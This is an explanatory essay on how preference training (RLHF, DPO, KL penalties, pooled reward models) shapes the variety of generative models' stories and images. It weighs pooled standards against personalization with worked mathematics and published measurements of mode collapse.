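# Should Generative Models Personalize Taste or Converge on a Shared Aesthetic?

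## Pooled preferences, personal taste and three ways to measure variety

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or music in response to a prompt, usually a short written request. Developers tune most of these models by asking people to compare outputs, then adjusting the model to produce more of what people chose. They usually merge everyone's choices into one score, so a single standard of quality shapes what every user gets. Critics worry that stories, pictures and songs will grow more alike as a result. The obvious alternative is personalization, which means fitting the standard to each user, but this raises the worry that people will encounter less and less outside their existing taste. The two worries concern different kinds of variety, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

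### One prompt, two users

Suppose two people each type "a home" into an image generator. One wants a cramped kitchen in loose ink lines, and the other wants a glass house on a cliff at dusk, photographed as if for an architecture magazine. The prompt specifies almost nothing about medium, light, wealth or country, so the model fills in those details based on its training. *Personalization (--p)*, a Midjourney product announcement, explains that a prompt leaves much "unspoken" and that the defaults that fill the gap are "really the combined biases and preferences of our community". Both users therefore get different pictures of much the same sort of house, because the model draws at random from one range of images, and that range leans toward what the community's votes favoured.

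A story prompt works the same way. Two readers may ask for a story about sisters, one wanting a reconciliation and the other an unhappy ending, and the request alone doesn't show which ending each reader wants.

### How the shared standard gets into a model

The lean enters late in training. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out the usual steps. Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Image generators begin from a comparable stage, with pictures and captions. A base model continues a prompt rather than answering it. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued with an executive order, a deadline under a gambling law and remarks about the 2009 calendar.

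Everything after this stage is called post-training. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate chosen examples of good answers to requests. Given the same opening, Tülu 3 405B, which had completed post-training, wrote two sentences about Bush and his dates in office.

Next, people compare two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert notes that the chosen output need not be correct or even good, only better than the other. Developers use many such choices, from many people, to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like an output for a given prompt and expresses this as a single number. In the last step, preference training, the generative model produces several outputs for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This method is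 called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A shorter method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on the paired choices, without a separate reward model. Both methods normally include a KL penalty, which keeps the tuned model close to the one it started from.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues work at Arena, a website where users vote between outputs without knowing which model made them. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), they fitted a reward model to about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. They then had an existing image model, FLUX.2-dev, produce 24 images for each training prompt and trained it toward the higher-scoring ones. When they used this score alone, the tuned model won only 51% of comparisons against the untuned version according to one automated judge and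 42% according to another. When they added checks on whether the image contained what the prompt asked for, the model's Arena rating from live human votes rose by 69 points. So a pooled standard, combined with these checks, does produce images that voters on the whole like better.

The reward model scores an image using only the prompt and the image, with no information about the person judging. This makes it a pooled reward model, so a given image gets the same score for both people who typed "a home". *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) states the assumption behind the classical method, that all annotators share one underlying reward function. The alternative is a per-user reward model, which gives each person a separate function.

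Pooling preferences hides whether raters disagree with each other or are each unsure. Suppose 60 of 100 raters firmly prefer the magazine photograph to the ink drawing, and the other 40 firmly prefer the drawing. The standard reward model gives the photograph a modest advantage, and it would give the same advantage if all 100 raters were unsure and each picked the photograph six times in ten. Preference training then makes photographs more common for everyone, including the 40 who prefer the drawing. In Lambert's account, preference modelling at best compresses many dimensions into one scalar function.

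This would matter little if people mostly agreed. Ordinary preference datasets are a poor guide to how much people disagree, because they often have only about three judgements per item. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) collected far more judgements per item on open-ended requests and found that annotators often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Some of that disagreement may come from inattention or mood rather than settled taste, so it is better treated as an upper limit on the disagreement that personal taste could explain than as a measurement of it.

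Users who want an image in ink can often get one by asking. But many people recognize what they like without being able to describe it beforehand, and strong preference training can override even an explicit request. Ban and colleagues reviewed 205 failures of an early version of their tuned model and found that it repeatedly replaced the requested style with cinematic photorealism. When one prompt asked for the storybook manner of the Swedish illustrator Elsa Beskow, the untuned model kept to it while the tuned model drifted toward a photograph. The team then built a detector that cancels the reward whenever photorealism replaces the requested style. The fault comes partly from optimizing too hard for an imperfect score, which could also happen with one person's reward model, though here the score came from popular votes.

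A single user can't easily notice any of this, and the web page *Generative AI mode collapse* gives a plausible reason. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few favoured answers even though many would do. According to the page, it persists because preference training makes each output look better, while the lost variety shows only across a large collection.

Some developers already offer personalization as an alternative to pooled preferences. Midjourney introduced it in June 2024 and at first required roughly 200 rankings or likes before the feature would work (Dataconomy, *midjourney model personalization guide*, 2024). *V7 Alpha* was the company's first model with personalization on by default. In its note on the later *Version 8.2*, Midjourney promises a much better grasp of each user's taste but gives no measurements.

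### Four people and four things to choose

Whether a pooled standard reduces variety, and whether personal standards would restore it, depends on which of three kinds of variety one measures. Within-person diversity is how wide a range of things one person makes or chooses. Distinctiveness is how much one person's works or choices differ from other people's. Aggregate diversity is how varied a whole population's works or choices are. "Homogenization" can mean a fall in distinctiveness or in aggregate diversity, and writers do not always say which.

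Ecologists have long made the same distinctions. Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment, defines alpha diversity as the average diversity of the subcommunities in a larger community, beta diversity as the variation between them, and gamma diversity as the diversity of the whole. The scheme also works when each subcommunity is a person instead of a patch of forest, and beta then measures how distinctive people are on average. Van Dam's *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) uses a version in which total diversity equals within-group diversity times between-group diversity.

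*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how widely these quantities can diverge. A platform carries only four items (A, B, C and D) and has four users. At first, each user consumes one item, different from everyone else's. Then a recommender system leads all four users to consume both A and B. Each user now consumes two items instead of one, but the number of different items consumed across the population falls from four to two. The table gives figures for this case and some others, counting items that have equal shares.

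| Change in what the four people consume | Within-person diversity | Distinctiveness (average) | Aggregate diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item each (A, B, C, D) → everyone A and B | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 4 → 2 |
| Everyone A and B → one item each | 2 → 1 | 1 → 4 | 2 → 4 |
| Everyone all four items → one item each | 4 → 1 | 1 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| One item each → AB, BC, CD, DA | 1 → 2 | 4 → 2 | 4 → 4 |

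The second row shows the reverse. Each person's range narrows, but people grow further apart, and the population as a whole becomes more varied. Holtz and colleagues found this pattern when Spotify personalized its podcast recommendations. The third row is in a way more troubling, because the total stays the same, and anyone who looked only at it would miss that every person had gone from four things to one.

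Two familiar complaints are about losing different kinds of variety. In a filter bubble, the title phrase of a 2011 book by Eli Pariser, personalization shows a person little outside their existing preferences, which reduces within-person diversity. In cultural flattening, groups, traditions or styles lose their differences as they all move toward one standard. This reduces distinctiveness, and usually aggregate diversity too. The first row of the table would cure four filter bubbles, but it is also a small model of cultural flattening. Moving to the second row reverses the flattening but leaves each person with only one item.

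The conflict is only partial. In the fourth row, each person gains a different new item, and the population keeps all four. Distinctiveness must still fall by half, because each person's range doubles while the total, which is the product of the two, stays the same. Whether this matters is a question of value that arithmetic cannot settle.

In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a survey of how researchers judge variation in language model output, Dhingra (2026) holds that conversational responses should vary across users but be consistent with each user's established preferences. On this view, averaged preferences provide too little variation across users. But critics of filter bubbles object to something close to this consistency, and Dhingra accepts that too much of it can narrow what a recommender system offers.

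### Counting with entropy and with embeddings

Real choices seldom come in equal shares, so researchers need a way to count uneven ones. The most common is Shannon entropy. Sort a person's choices into categories, write s for the share that falls in each category, and compute

H = −Σ s ln s.

Someone who keeps to one category scores 0, and someone who splits their choices evenly between two scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Raising e to the power H converts the score into an effective number of categories, which the table uses. An even split between two categories gives 2, and a 90/10 split gives about 1.4. Applying the same formula to everyone's combined choices gives aggregate diversity.

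Entropy can only measure variety across the categories it is given. Spotify had thirteen podcast tags at the time of its experiment, so a listener's entropy would not have changed if they moved from one kind of comedy to a very different kind. The formula also doesn't account for how similar the categories are, so two neighbouring genres count as much as two with nothing in common. And a person who has made only one choice scores zero, whatever their taste.

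The effective number can also hide the shape of a distribution. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for metaphors about time and labelled what each response compared time to. Among the responses that committed to one metaphor, 85% used a river and the rest were scattered over many minor images. The effective number for these responses was 1.86, which could suggest two similarly common images.

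Categories are hard to define for free text, so researchers mostly use embeddings. A trained model called an encoder turns each text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. Lower similarity means more diversity, so researchers average it over all pairs of one person's texts to measure within-person diversity, between one person's texts and everyone else's to measure distinctiveness, and over all pairs in the population to measure aggregate diversity.

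The method is easy to run and detects similarities that no tag would record, but it can also respond to irrelevant features such as text length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 Reddit comments and cut each one to its first 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 150. With DeBERTa, an encoder that was not trained to judge sentence similarity, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 merely because the excerpts got longer. It also rose with BGE, an encoder trained for that purpose, from 0.452 to 0.612, but stayed nearly flat with mpnet, another encoder of the same type. An earlier study by Liu had found that after late 2022, relative to the previous trend, conservative commenters' posts became more alike by a larger amount than liberal commenters' posts did. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one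 of similar length, 81% of that difference reappeared.

An encoder may also miss the kind of variety in question. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, compared roughly 800 essays by people with as many by language models on the same topics. With an encoder for meaning, the average distance between essays was almost the same, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With an encoder for style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The style result is surely more relevant to a dispute about taste, and a study that used only the usual encoder for meaning would have missed it. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) tested 21 measures built on embeddings, found that none performed perfectly, and recommends choosing the encoder to suit the kind of diversity of interest. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), an experiment on writing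 with AI, instead fixed a set of measures in advance, some for wording and some for style.

Even with a suitable encoder, a similarity score means little without a baseline. Answers to different prompts have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.11, and almost any set of answers to one prompt looks uniform by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had taken as a sign of convergence. A comparison with what a group of people write for the same prompt would be more informative.

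## What the mathematics predicts when one model serves many tastes

In theory, the standard method of preference training has an exact solution, so one can calculate how much variety it should leave without measuring any output. That amount depends on how raters split, what the starting model already favoured, and the strength of the KL penalty.

### From votes to outputs

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of paired choices, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer y a reward r(y) and assumes that a rater picks y over another answer y′ with probability

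exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))].

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With no gap, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and with a gap of 1 the rater picks the one with the higher reward about 73% of the time. Developers choose the rewards that best fit the votes. If a share p of raters chose y, the best-fitting gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). In the earlier example, 60 of 100 raters preferred a magazine photograph of a home to an ink drawing, so the photograph's reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

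Preference training then looks for output probabilities that earn a high average reward without moving far from the starting model. Write q₀(y) for the probability that the starting model produces y, and q(y) for the tuned model's probability. The training algorithm tries to maximize

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/q₀(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives this objective as the standard one for RLHF, and DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

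*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so one adds that condition with a multiplier λ and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

r(y) − β(ln[q(y)/q₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Since λ and β are the same for every answer, this rearranges to

q(y) ∝ q₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Training multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

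Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the fitted Bradley-Terry reward into this solution. With two possible answers, exp(r(y)) is proportional to the share of raters who prefer y, and therefore

q(y) ∝ q₀(y) × p^(1/β).

The tuned model's odds of giving one answer rather than the other are the starting model's odds multiplied by the odds of the vote raised to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the tuned model would produce the photograph if the starting model produced both pictures equally often.

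| Raters who prefer the photograph | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

An 80/20 vote has odds of 4 to 1. Setting β = 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, which is a little over a million to 1, so the fifth of raters in the minority would get their preferred picture about once in a million requests.

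Slocum and colleagues suggest that even when a person barely cares which of two synonyms is used, the tuned model would choose one of them nearly all the time. Their formula supports this only when the penalty, β, is very weak. A 51/49 preference becomes 98% at β = 0.01 but 60% at β = 0.1. An exact tie leaves the relative probability of the two words unchanged, because tuning multiplies both starting probabilities by the same factor. Severe concentration occurs when raters clearly prefer one word or when β is very small.

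### Preference collapse and the entropy remedy

Real starting models are seldom neutral between two answers. Suppose the starting model produces 99 ink drawings for every photograph, but 60% of raters prefer the photograph. At β = 1, the raters' preference multiplies the photograph's odds by only 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 99 and the tuned model produces the photograph about 1.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so 37% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces this bias to the starting model and uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. The example shows that a skewed starting model can also override the majority's preference.

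Xiao and colleagues checked how lopsided real models are by generating random pairs of responses with two small language models. The starting model's relative probability for one response in each pair was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is partly responsible. A response's probability is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If so, many of these pairs are lopsided because one response is longer, and the check is weak evidence that the starting model favours one taste over another.

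Removing the KL penalty makes matters worse, although both teams blame the penalty. In Xiao and colleagues' own example, a model trained without the penalty on a 51/49 vote gives only the majority's answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the general point that if one output has the highest reward, the optimal model without a penalty produces only that output, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the collapse to reward maximization itself and treats the penalty as only counteracting it. This seems to fit the algebra better than blaming the penalty.

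A better, narrower complaint against the penalty is that a single number, β, sets the strength of both its terms. One term rewards the tuned model for high Shannon entropy, the same quantity that measures the variety of a person's choices. The other rewards it for outputs to which the starting model gave high probability. A developer who wants more entropy has to raise β, which also strengthens the second reward.

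Soft Preference Learning, the remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the two terms separate weights, α for entropy and β for the pull of the starting model. The optimum becomes

q(y) ∝ q₀(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference training. Setting α = 1 makes the output proportional to the vote, so a 60/40 vote produces a 60/40 mix if the starting model was neutral. Even the starting ratio of 99 drawings to one photograph does much less harm, since at α = 1 and β = 0.1 the tuned model would produce the photograph 49% of the time.

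Developers may not want fully proportional output. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small model, with a pure entropy term and no pull toward the starting model, it failed to write natural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable each successive token is, was about 2,344, against about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They think this happened because meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, so even a small probability for each adds up. They then applied the entropy term only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model, which restored readable text and still brought the output closer to the reward model's preferences. Slocum and colleagues' models stayed readable at much higher entropy weights, but quality eventually fell, and the best results came from settings between ordinary training and full proportionality.

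### Variety is not personalization

Suppose the remedy worked perfectly, so that the model produced each kind of image in proportion to the number of users who want it. Of 100 users, 60 want the photograph and 40 want the drawing, but the model has no information about which users want which. If it produces the photograph 60% of the time at random, users who want the photograph get it with probability 0.6 and users who want the drawing get it with probability 0.4. On average, this suits 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of users, while always producing the photograph would suit 60%. Proportional output is fairer to the minority, but it suits fewer people on a single request. A model with information about each user's preference would suit everyone.

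The table separates three kinds of variety to show where the difference is. It gives each as an effective number of pictures, counted over many requests by the same users.

| What the model produces | Users suited by one output | Within-person diversity | Distinctiveness (average) | Aggregate diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the photograph | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A random 60/40 mix for everyone | 52% | 1.96 | 1 | 1.96 |
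| Each user's preferred picture | 100% | 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

The random mix and personalization produce the same aggregate diversity, so measuring only the aggregate would not distinguish them. With the random mix, every user sees the same variety of pictures, whereas personalization shows each user only one kind, which differs from user to user.

Random variety does much better when people can choose from several outputs. With four independent draws from the 60/40 mix, at least one picture would suit 97% of those who want the photograph and 87% of those who want the drawing, or 93% of all users. Four draws from the model that always produces the photograph would still suit 60%. Slocum and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where correctness determines which attempt is chosen. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but the more varied model beat it by 10% on the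 hardest school-level problems when 128 attempts were allowed.

### How a compromise can win

An answer can also get the highest pooled score without being anyone's favourite. Suppose two groups of equal size give each of three stories a score out of ten.

| | First camp | Second camp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Story B | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Story C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Story C has the highest average, although no one ranks it first. It would be a defensible choice for a publisher that could print only one story. But a generative model can write a different story for each reader and, given each reader's camp, would write everyone a story they rate 9.

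Whether preference training arrives at C depends on how people vote. If every reader always picks the story with the higher score, each pair of stories splits the votes evenly, and the reward model rates all three the same. Real choices are noisier. If each reader instead chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, taking these scores as the rewards, C gets about 5% of the first camp's votes against A and 98% of the second camp's. That is 51.5% overall, and C gets the same share against B. A model tuned from equal starting probabilities would then write C 47% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it would write C 99.4% of the time, so almost every reader would get a story they score 6, even though C barely leads in the votes.

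This example reflects a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the other options on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to pooled votes ranks answers in the same order as their Borda counts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for an answer must equal its average win rate in the votes, which is its Borda count. The predicted win rate rises with the answer's reward, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

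Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some people strongly support. They also report the classic criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. This criticism applies fairly directly to taste, but in the example of the three stories, the bland story's advantage depends on how people choose. When readers are perfectly consistent, the bland story only ties.

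Because the rule counts votes and not strength of feeling, it can also favour a majority's weak preference over a minority's strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, while the few who need it need it badly. Mentioning the grant does more good than harm on average, but most customers vote against it, so training makes the assistant mention it less. They call the missing fact, here the rater's income, hidden context. Hidden context does not distort the ranking if it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the votes then rank answers by average benefit. Taste will often not meet that condition, because a distinctive story divides its readers more than a bland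 one does.

An answer's Borda count also depends on which other answers it is compared with. Halpern and colleagues point out that a generative model tends to produce many near-copies of a few answers, and that adding these copies to the comparisons can change the rewards even when nobody's preferences have changed. Some apparent popular taste may therefore reflect which answers raters happened to see.

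More votes of the same kind would not reveal the camps, because single votes, once pooled, look the same whether raters disagree or are merely unsure. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover the types of rater, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. A reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer, instead of a single score, can at least help a developer detect hidden disagreement, though it does not show which users are on which side. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted such models to a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation when they fitted each set of judgements alone, but 0.53 when they pooled them.

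### A preference for the familiar

Under the two-outcome formula, if a hundred jokes about coffee are equally good, training should keep them in the proportions in which the starting model produced them. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters favor some equally good responses over others because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency called typicality bias. This bias is in the data, so it would remain even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimization.

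Zhang and colleagues model the reward as an answer's true usefulness plus a weight t times ln q₀(y), taking the probability that a base model gives to a text as a measure of how typical it is. Putting this into the solution above gives

q(y) ∝ q₀(y)^(1 + t/β) × exp(true usefulness of y / β).

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor matters. Any t above zero makes the exponent larger than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

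To estimate the weight, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The fitted weight was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another from a different developer.

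With t = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent in the formula is 6.7, and two equally good jokes that the starting model told in a ratio of 60 to 40 end up at about 94 to 6. These numbers are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated the weight from the average probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole response, and the rating data used its own scale. It is also unclear how much of the effect is bias, since one of two equally correct responses can be clearer, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The finding establishes that raters prefer more typical text when correctness is equal, but not when quality is equal, which is harder to control for in a story or a poem.

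Typicality bias matters for personalization because it does not depend on raters disagreeing. If every rater leans toward the familiar, reward models trained separately on each person's choices will all learn the same bias.

### When the argument fails

A divided vote may reflect mistakes rather than the differences in taste assumed so far. Suppose everyone would, on reflection, prefer the same answer, but one vote in five goes wrong through haste or inattention. The votes then split 80/20, as they would if 20% of people had different taste. Proportional output would give everyone the worse answer a fifth of the time, while ordinary preference training would almost never give it. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset used by Slocum and colleagues, who acknowledge this problem and cite work attributing much of the disagreement to random error. Amplifying the majority is therefore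 useful where an answer can be wrong, but harmful where the minority likes something else.

Real training also departs from the formula, whose derivation assumes that the model can represent any set of output probabilities and that training finds the best one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when the model cannot reach the ideal distribution, training with a weak penalty tends to concentrate it on ever fewer acceptable outputs, which is worse than the formula predicts. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise argues that common training algorithms settle on a single kind of high-reward answer despite the penalty. Both papers study tasks where an answer passes or fails, so applying their results to stories and pictures requires some caution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a more reassuring theorem, which says that the penalty prevents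 collapse because the optimum gives every option some probability above zero. The optimum does do this, but the probability can be so small that an option appears only once in a million requests.

Other departures from the formula leave more variety than it predicts. Developers often stop training before it reaches the optimum, which keeps the model closer to where it started. Values of β are also easy to misread, because the exponent 1/β applies only when the reward is in Bradley-Terry units. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses β = 0.01 for generating images from text, but its reward is a yes-or-no judgement against written criteria, so this β does not imply that the model raises the odds of a popular vote to the hundredth power.

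Preference training does not cause all of the change. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that language models can be less varied or more varied than the human data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) generated short stories with two families of small language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training. They used a base model from the other family to measure how surprising each story was. Compared with stories from before fine-tuning, Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. OLMo-2's were 9.2% and 7.0% less surprising. On this measure, the stories became more predictable before preference training began, so the formula cannot explain that change. However, predictable stories can still differ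 from one another, and the test used only ten prompts.

Finally, the formula describes one model at a time, so different companies' models need not agree. Suppose 51% of one company's raters prefer the photograph and 51% of another's prefer the drawing. At β = 0.01, and from neutral starting models, the first company's model would produce the photograph 98% of the time, and the second's would produce the drawing just as often. The same amplification that makes each model's output uniform would also make the two models differ from each other.

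Companies will converge only if their inputs lean the same way. This is quite possible because base models learn from overlapping collections of text, and typicality bias would push each of them toward whatever is most common there. Nik Khah and Bahreini's stories give some evidence on both sides. Each family's trained model scored its own family's later stories as increasingly familiar, and the other family's trained model gave largely similar scores, which points to a shared chatbot style. When the researchers subtracted that shared part, about two-thirds of the change across stages remained for OLMo-2 and a little under half for Zephyr, so a good part of what these models acquired in training was particular to their family.

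## Measurements of how alike models' stories and images are

One can calculate how strongly preference training should concentrate a model's output, but it takes measurement to show how much variety was lost before that training and whether models from different companies converge on similar outputs. Researchers have tried to measure both by collecting large numbers of stories, poems and pictures and comparing them. The best studies also compare them with what people made from the same starting point.

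### Where in training the variety goes

Much of the evidence about training comes from OLMo, a family of language models for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and the model at each stage. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four stages of one OLMo model with 32 billion parameters: the base model, and the same model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark. Each version continued stories by human authors. The team cut every story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, collected five continuations from each cut, and compared them with what the author had written next.

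Most of the stories (3,023) were literary fiction published in *The New Yorker* from 1945 to 2019. Another 230 came from workshops in which 28 recruited writers responded to set prompts, and the remaining 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish without review.

Li and colleagues measured how unevenly a story moves between topics. They turned each sentence into an embedding, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A story scores high if it stays on one subject for a page and then jumps to another, and low if it moves in equal steps. They also used a style encoder to measure how much style varied from story to story and how far a set of continuations was from the human ones in style. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

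| | Human authors | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of steps between topics | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style across stories (human authors = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from the human authors' style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The narrowing starts before preference training. The base model already moves between topics 8% more evenly than human authors do, and the gap grows to 15% after supervised fine-tuning and 22% after DPO. In style, the base model varies six times as much across stories as the human authors do, which Li and colleagues regard partly as instability. Supervised fine-tuning removes most of this variation, leaving the model slightly below the human level, and DPO then cuts it to about half that level. Supervised fine-tuning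 therefore causes the larger drop in stylistic variation from the base model, but DPO accounts for more of the shortfall relative to human authors.

Variation in style among the five continuations of the same opening fell only to 0.83 of the base model's level after supervised fine-tuning, and then to about 0.4 after DPO. So a user who asks for several versions of one story loses the most variety at DPO, whereas the differences between continuations of different stories, such as those many users would request, shrink most at supervised fine-tuning. The change at supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret than the later ones, because the base model received only the story to continue, while the tuned versions received it with an instruction, in a chat format.

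Training also changed the emotional tone of the model's writing, from more dramatic than the human authors' to less dramatic. A classifier labelled 20% of the human authors' sentences as conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and about 7.5% of the final model's. In the same order, the figures were 21%, 33% and 13% for surprise and curiosity, and 29%, 13% and 45% for neutral sentences.

Literary fiction lost the most drama. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up about 41% of the human-written sentences in *The New Yorker*, and the final model's share was 21 percentage points lower. The drop was about 7 points for the workshop stories and 6 for StoryStar, because the human versions of those stories had less drama. The differences between the three sources mostly disappeared. The gap in emotional charge between the most and least dramatic sources shrank from 17.8 points to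 3.3, and the largest distance in style between any two sources fell from 0.61 to 0.01. This small-scale cultural flattening happened even though the model had been given between 40% and 90% of each story and was supposed to continue in the same style.

*The New Yorker* is professionally edited, and the final model moves away from it. Li and colleagues reasonably cite this against the idea that the model has learned to trim excess and make the style consistent, as a good editor does. They also argue that the final model ends up farther from human emotion than the base model was, but their percentages don't support this. On conflict and on surprise, the final model is closer to the human authors in percentage points, though it falls on the opposite side of them from the base model. They also did not ask readers whether the continuations felt flat. With three other model families, Qwen, Llama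 and Gemma, they could compare only the base model with the final one. Emotional charge fell in all nine combinations of family and source, but the loss of variety in style was less uniform.

Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF reduces variety relative to supervised fine-tuning. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, this held for summaries of texts but not for answers to general instructions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) helps to reconcile the accounts. It followed three versions of Olmo 3 through the same sequence of training stages with different data. Variety fell most during supervised fine-tuning when the examples for that stage came from only two teacher models, and during DPO when they came from a broader mix of sources. On some tasks nearly all of the loss came from wrong answers disappearing, and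 on others most of it was a loss of variety among correct answers. The second kind of loss is the one that matters for taste, because a story can't be wrong in the way those answers can.

The same study reports that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty reversed a modest part of the narrowing caused by DPO. This makes sense because the penalty would have kept the model close to its starting point, which DPO had already narrowed.

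### Eleven words in most of the stories

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models (GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, OLMo 7B Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) to write a story, without specifying anything about it. They used five wordings of the request and collected 1,000 stories per wording from each model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (including keeper, clockmaker and baker) and one place, the lighthouse, which appeared in 51.2% of the stories. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

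Plenty of human stories would also include a baker or a mayor, so the 88.3% figure means little without a comparison. Hamilton and Mimno counted the same words in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021. The models differed most from the novelists in their use of the names and "lighthouse". Relative to text length, they used "Elias" about 900 times as often as the novelists and "lighthouse" about 550 times as often, but "baker" only 8 times as often.

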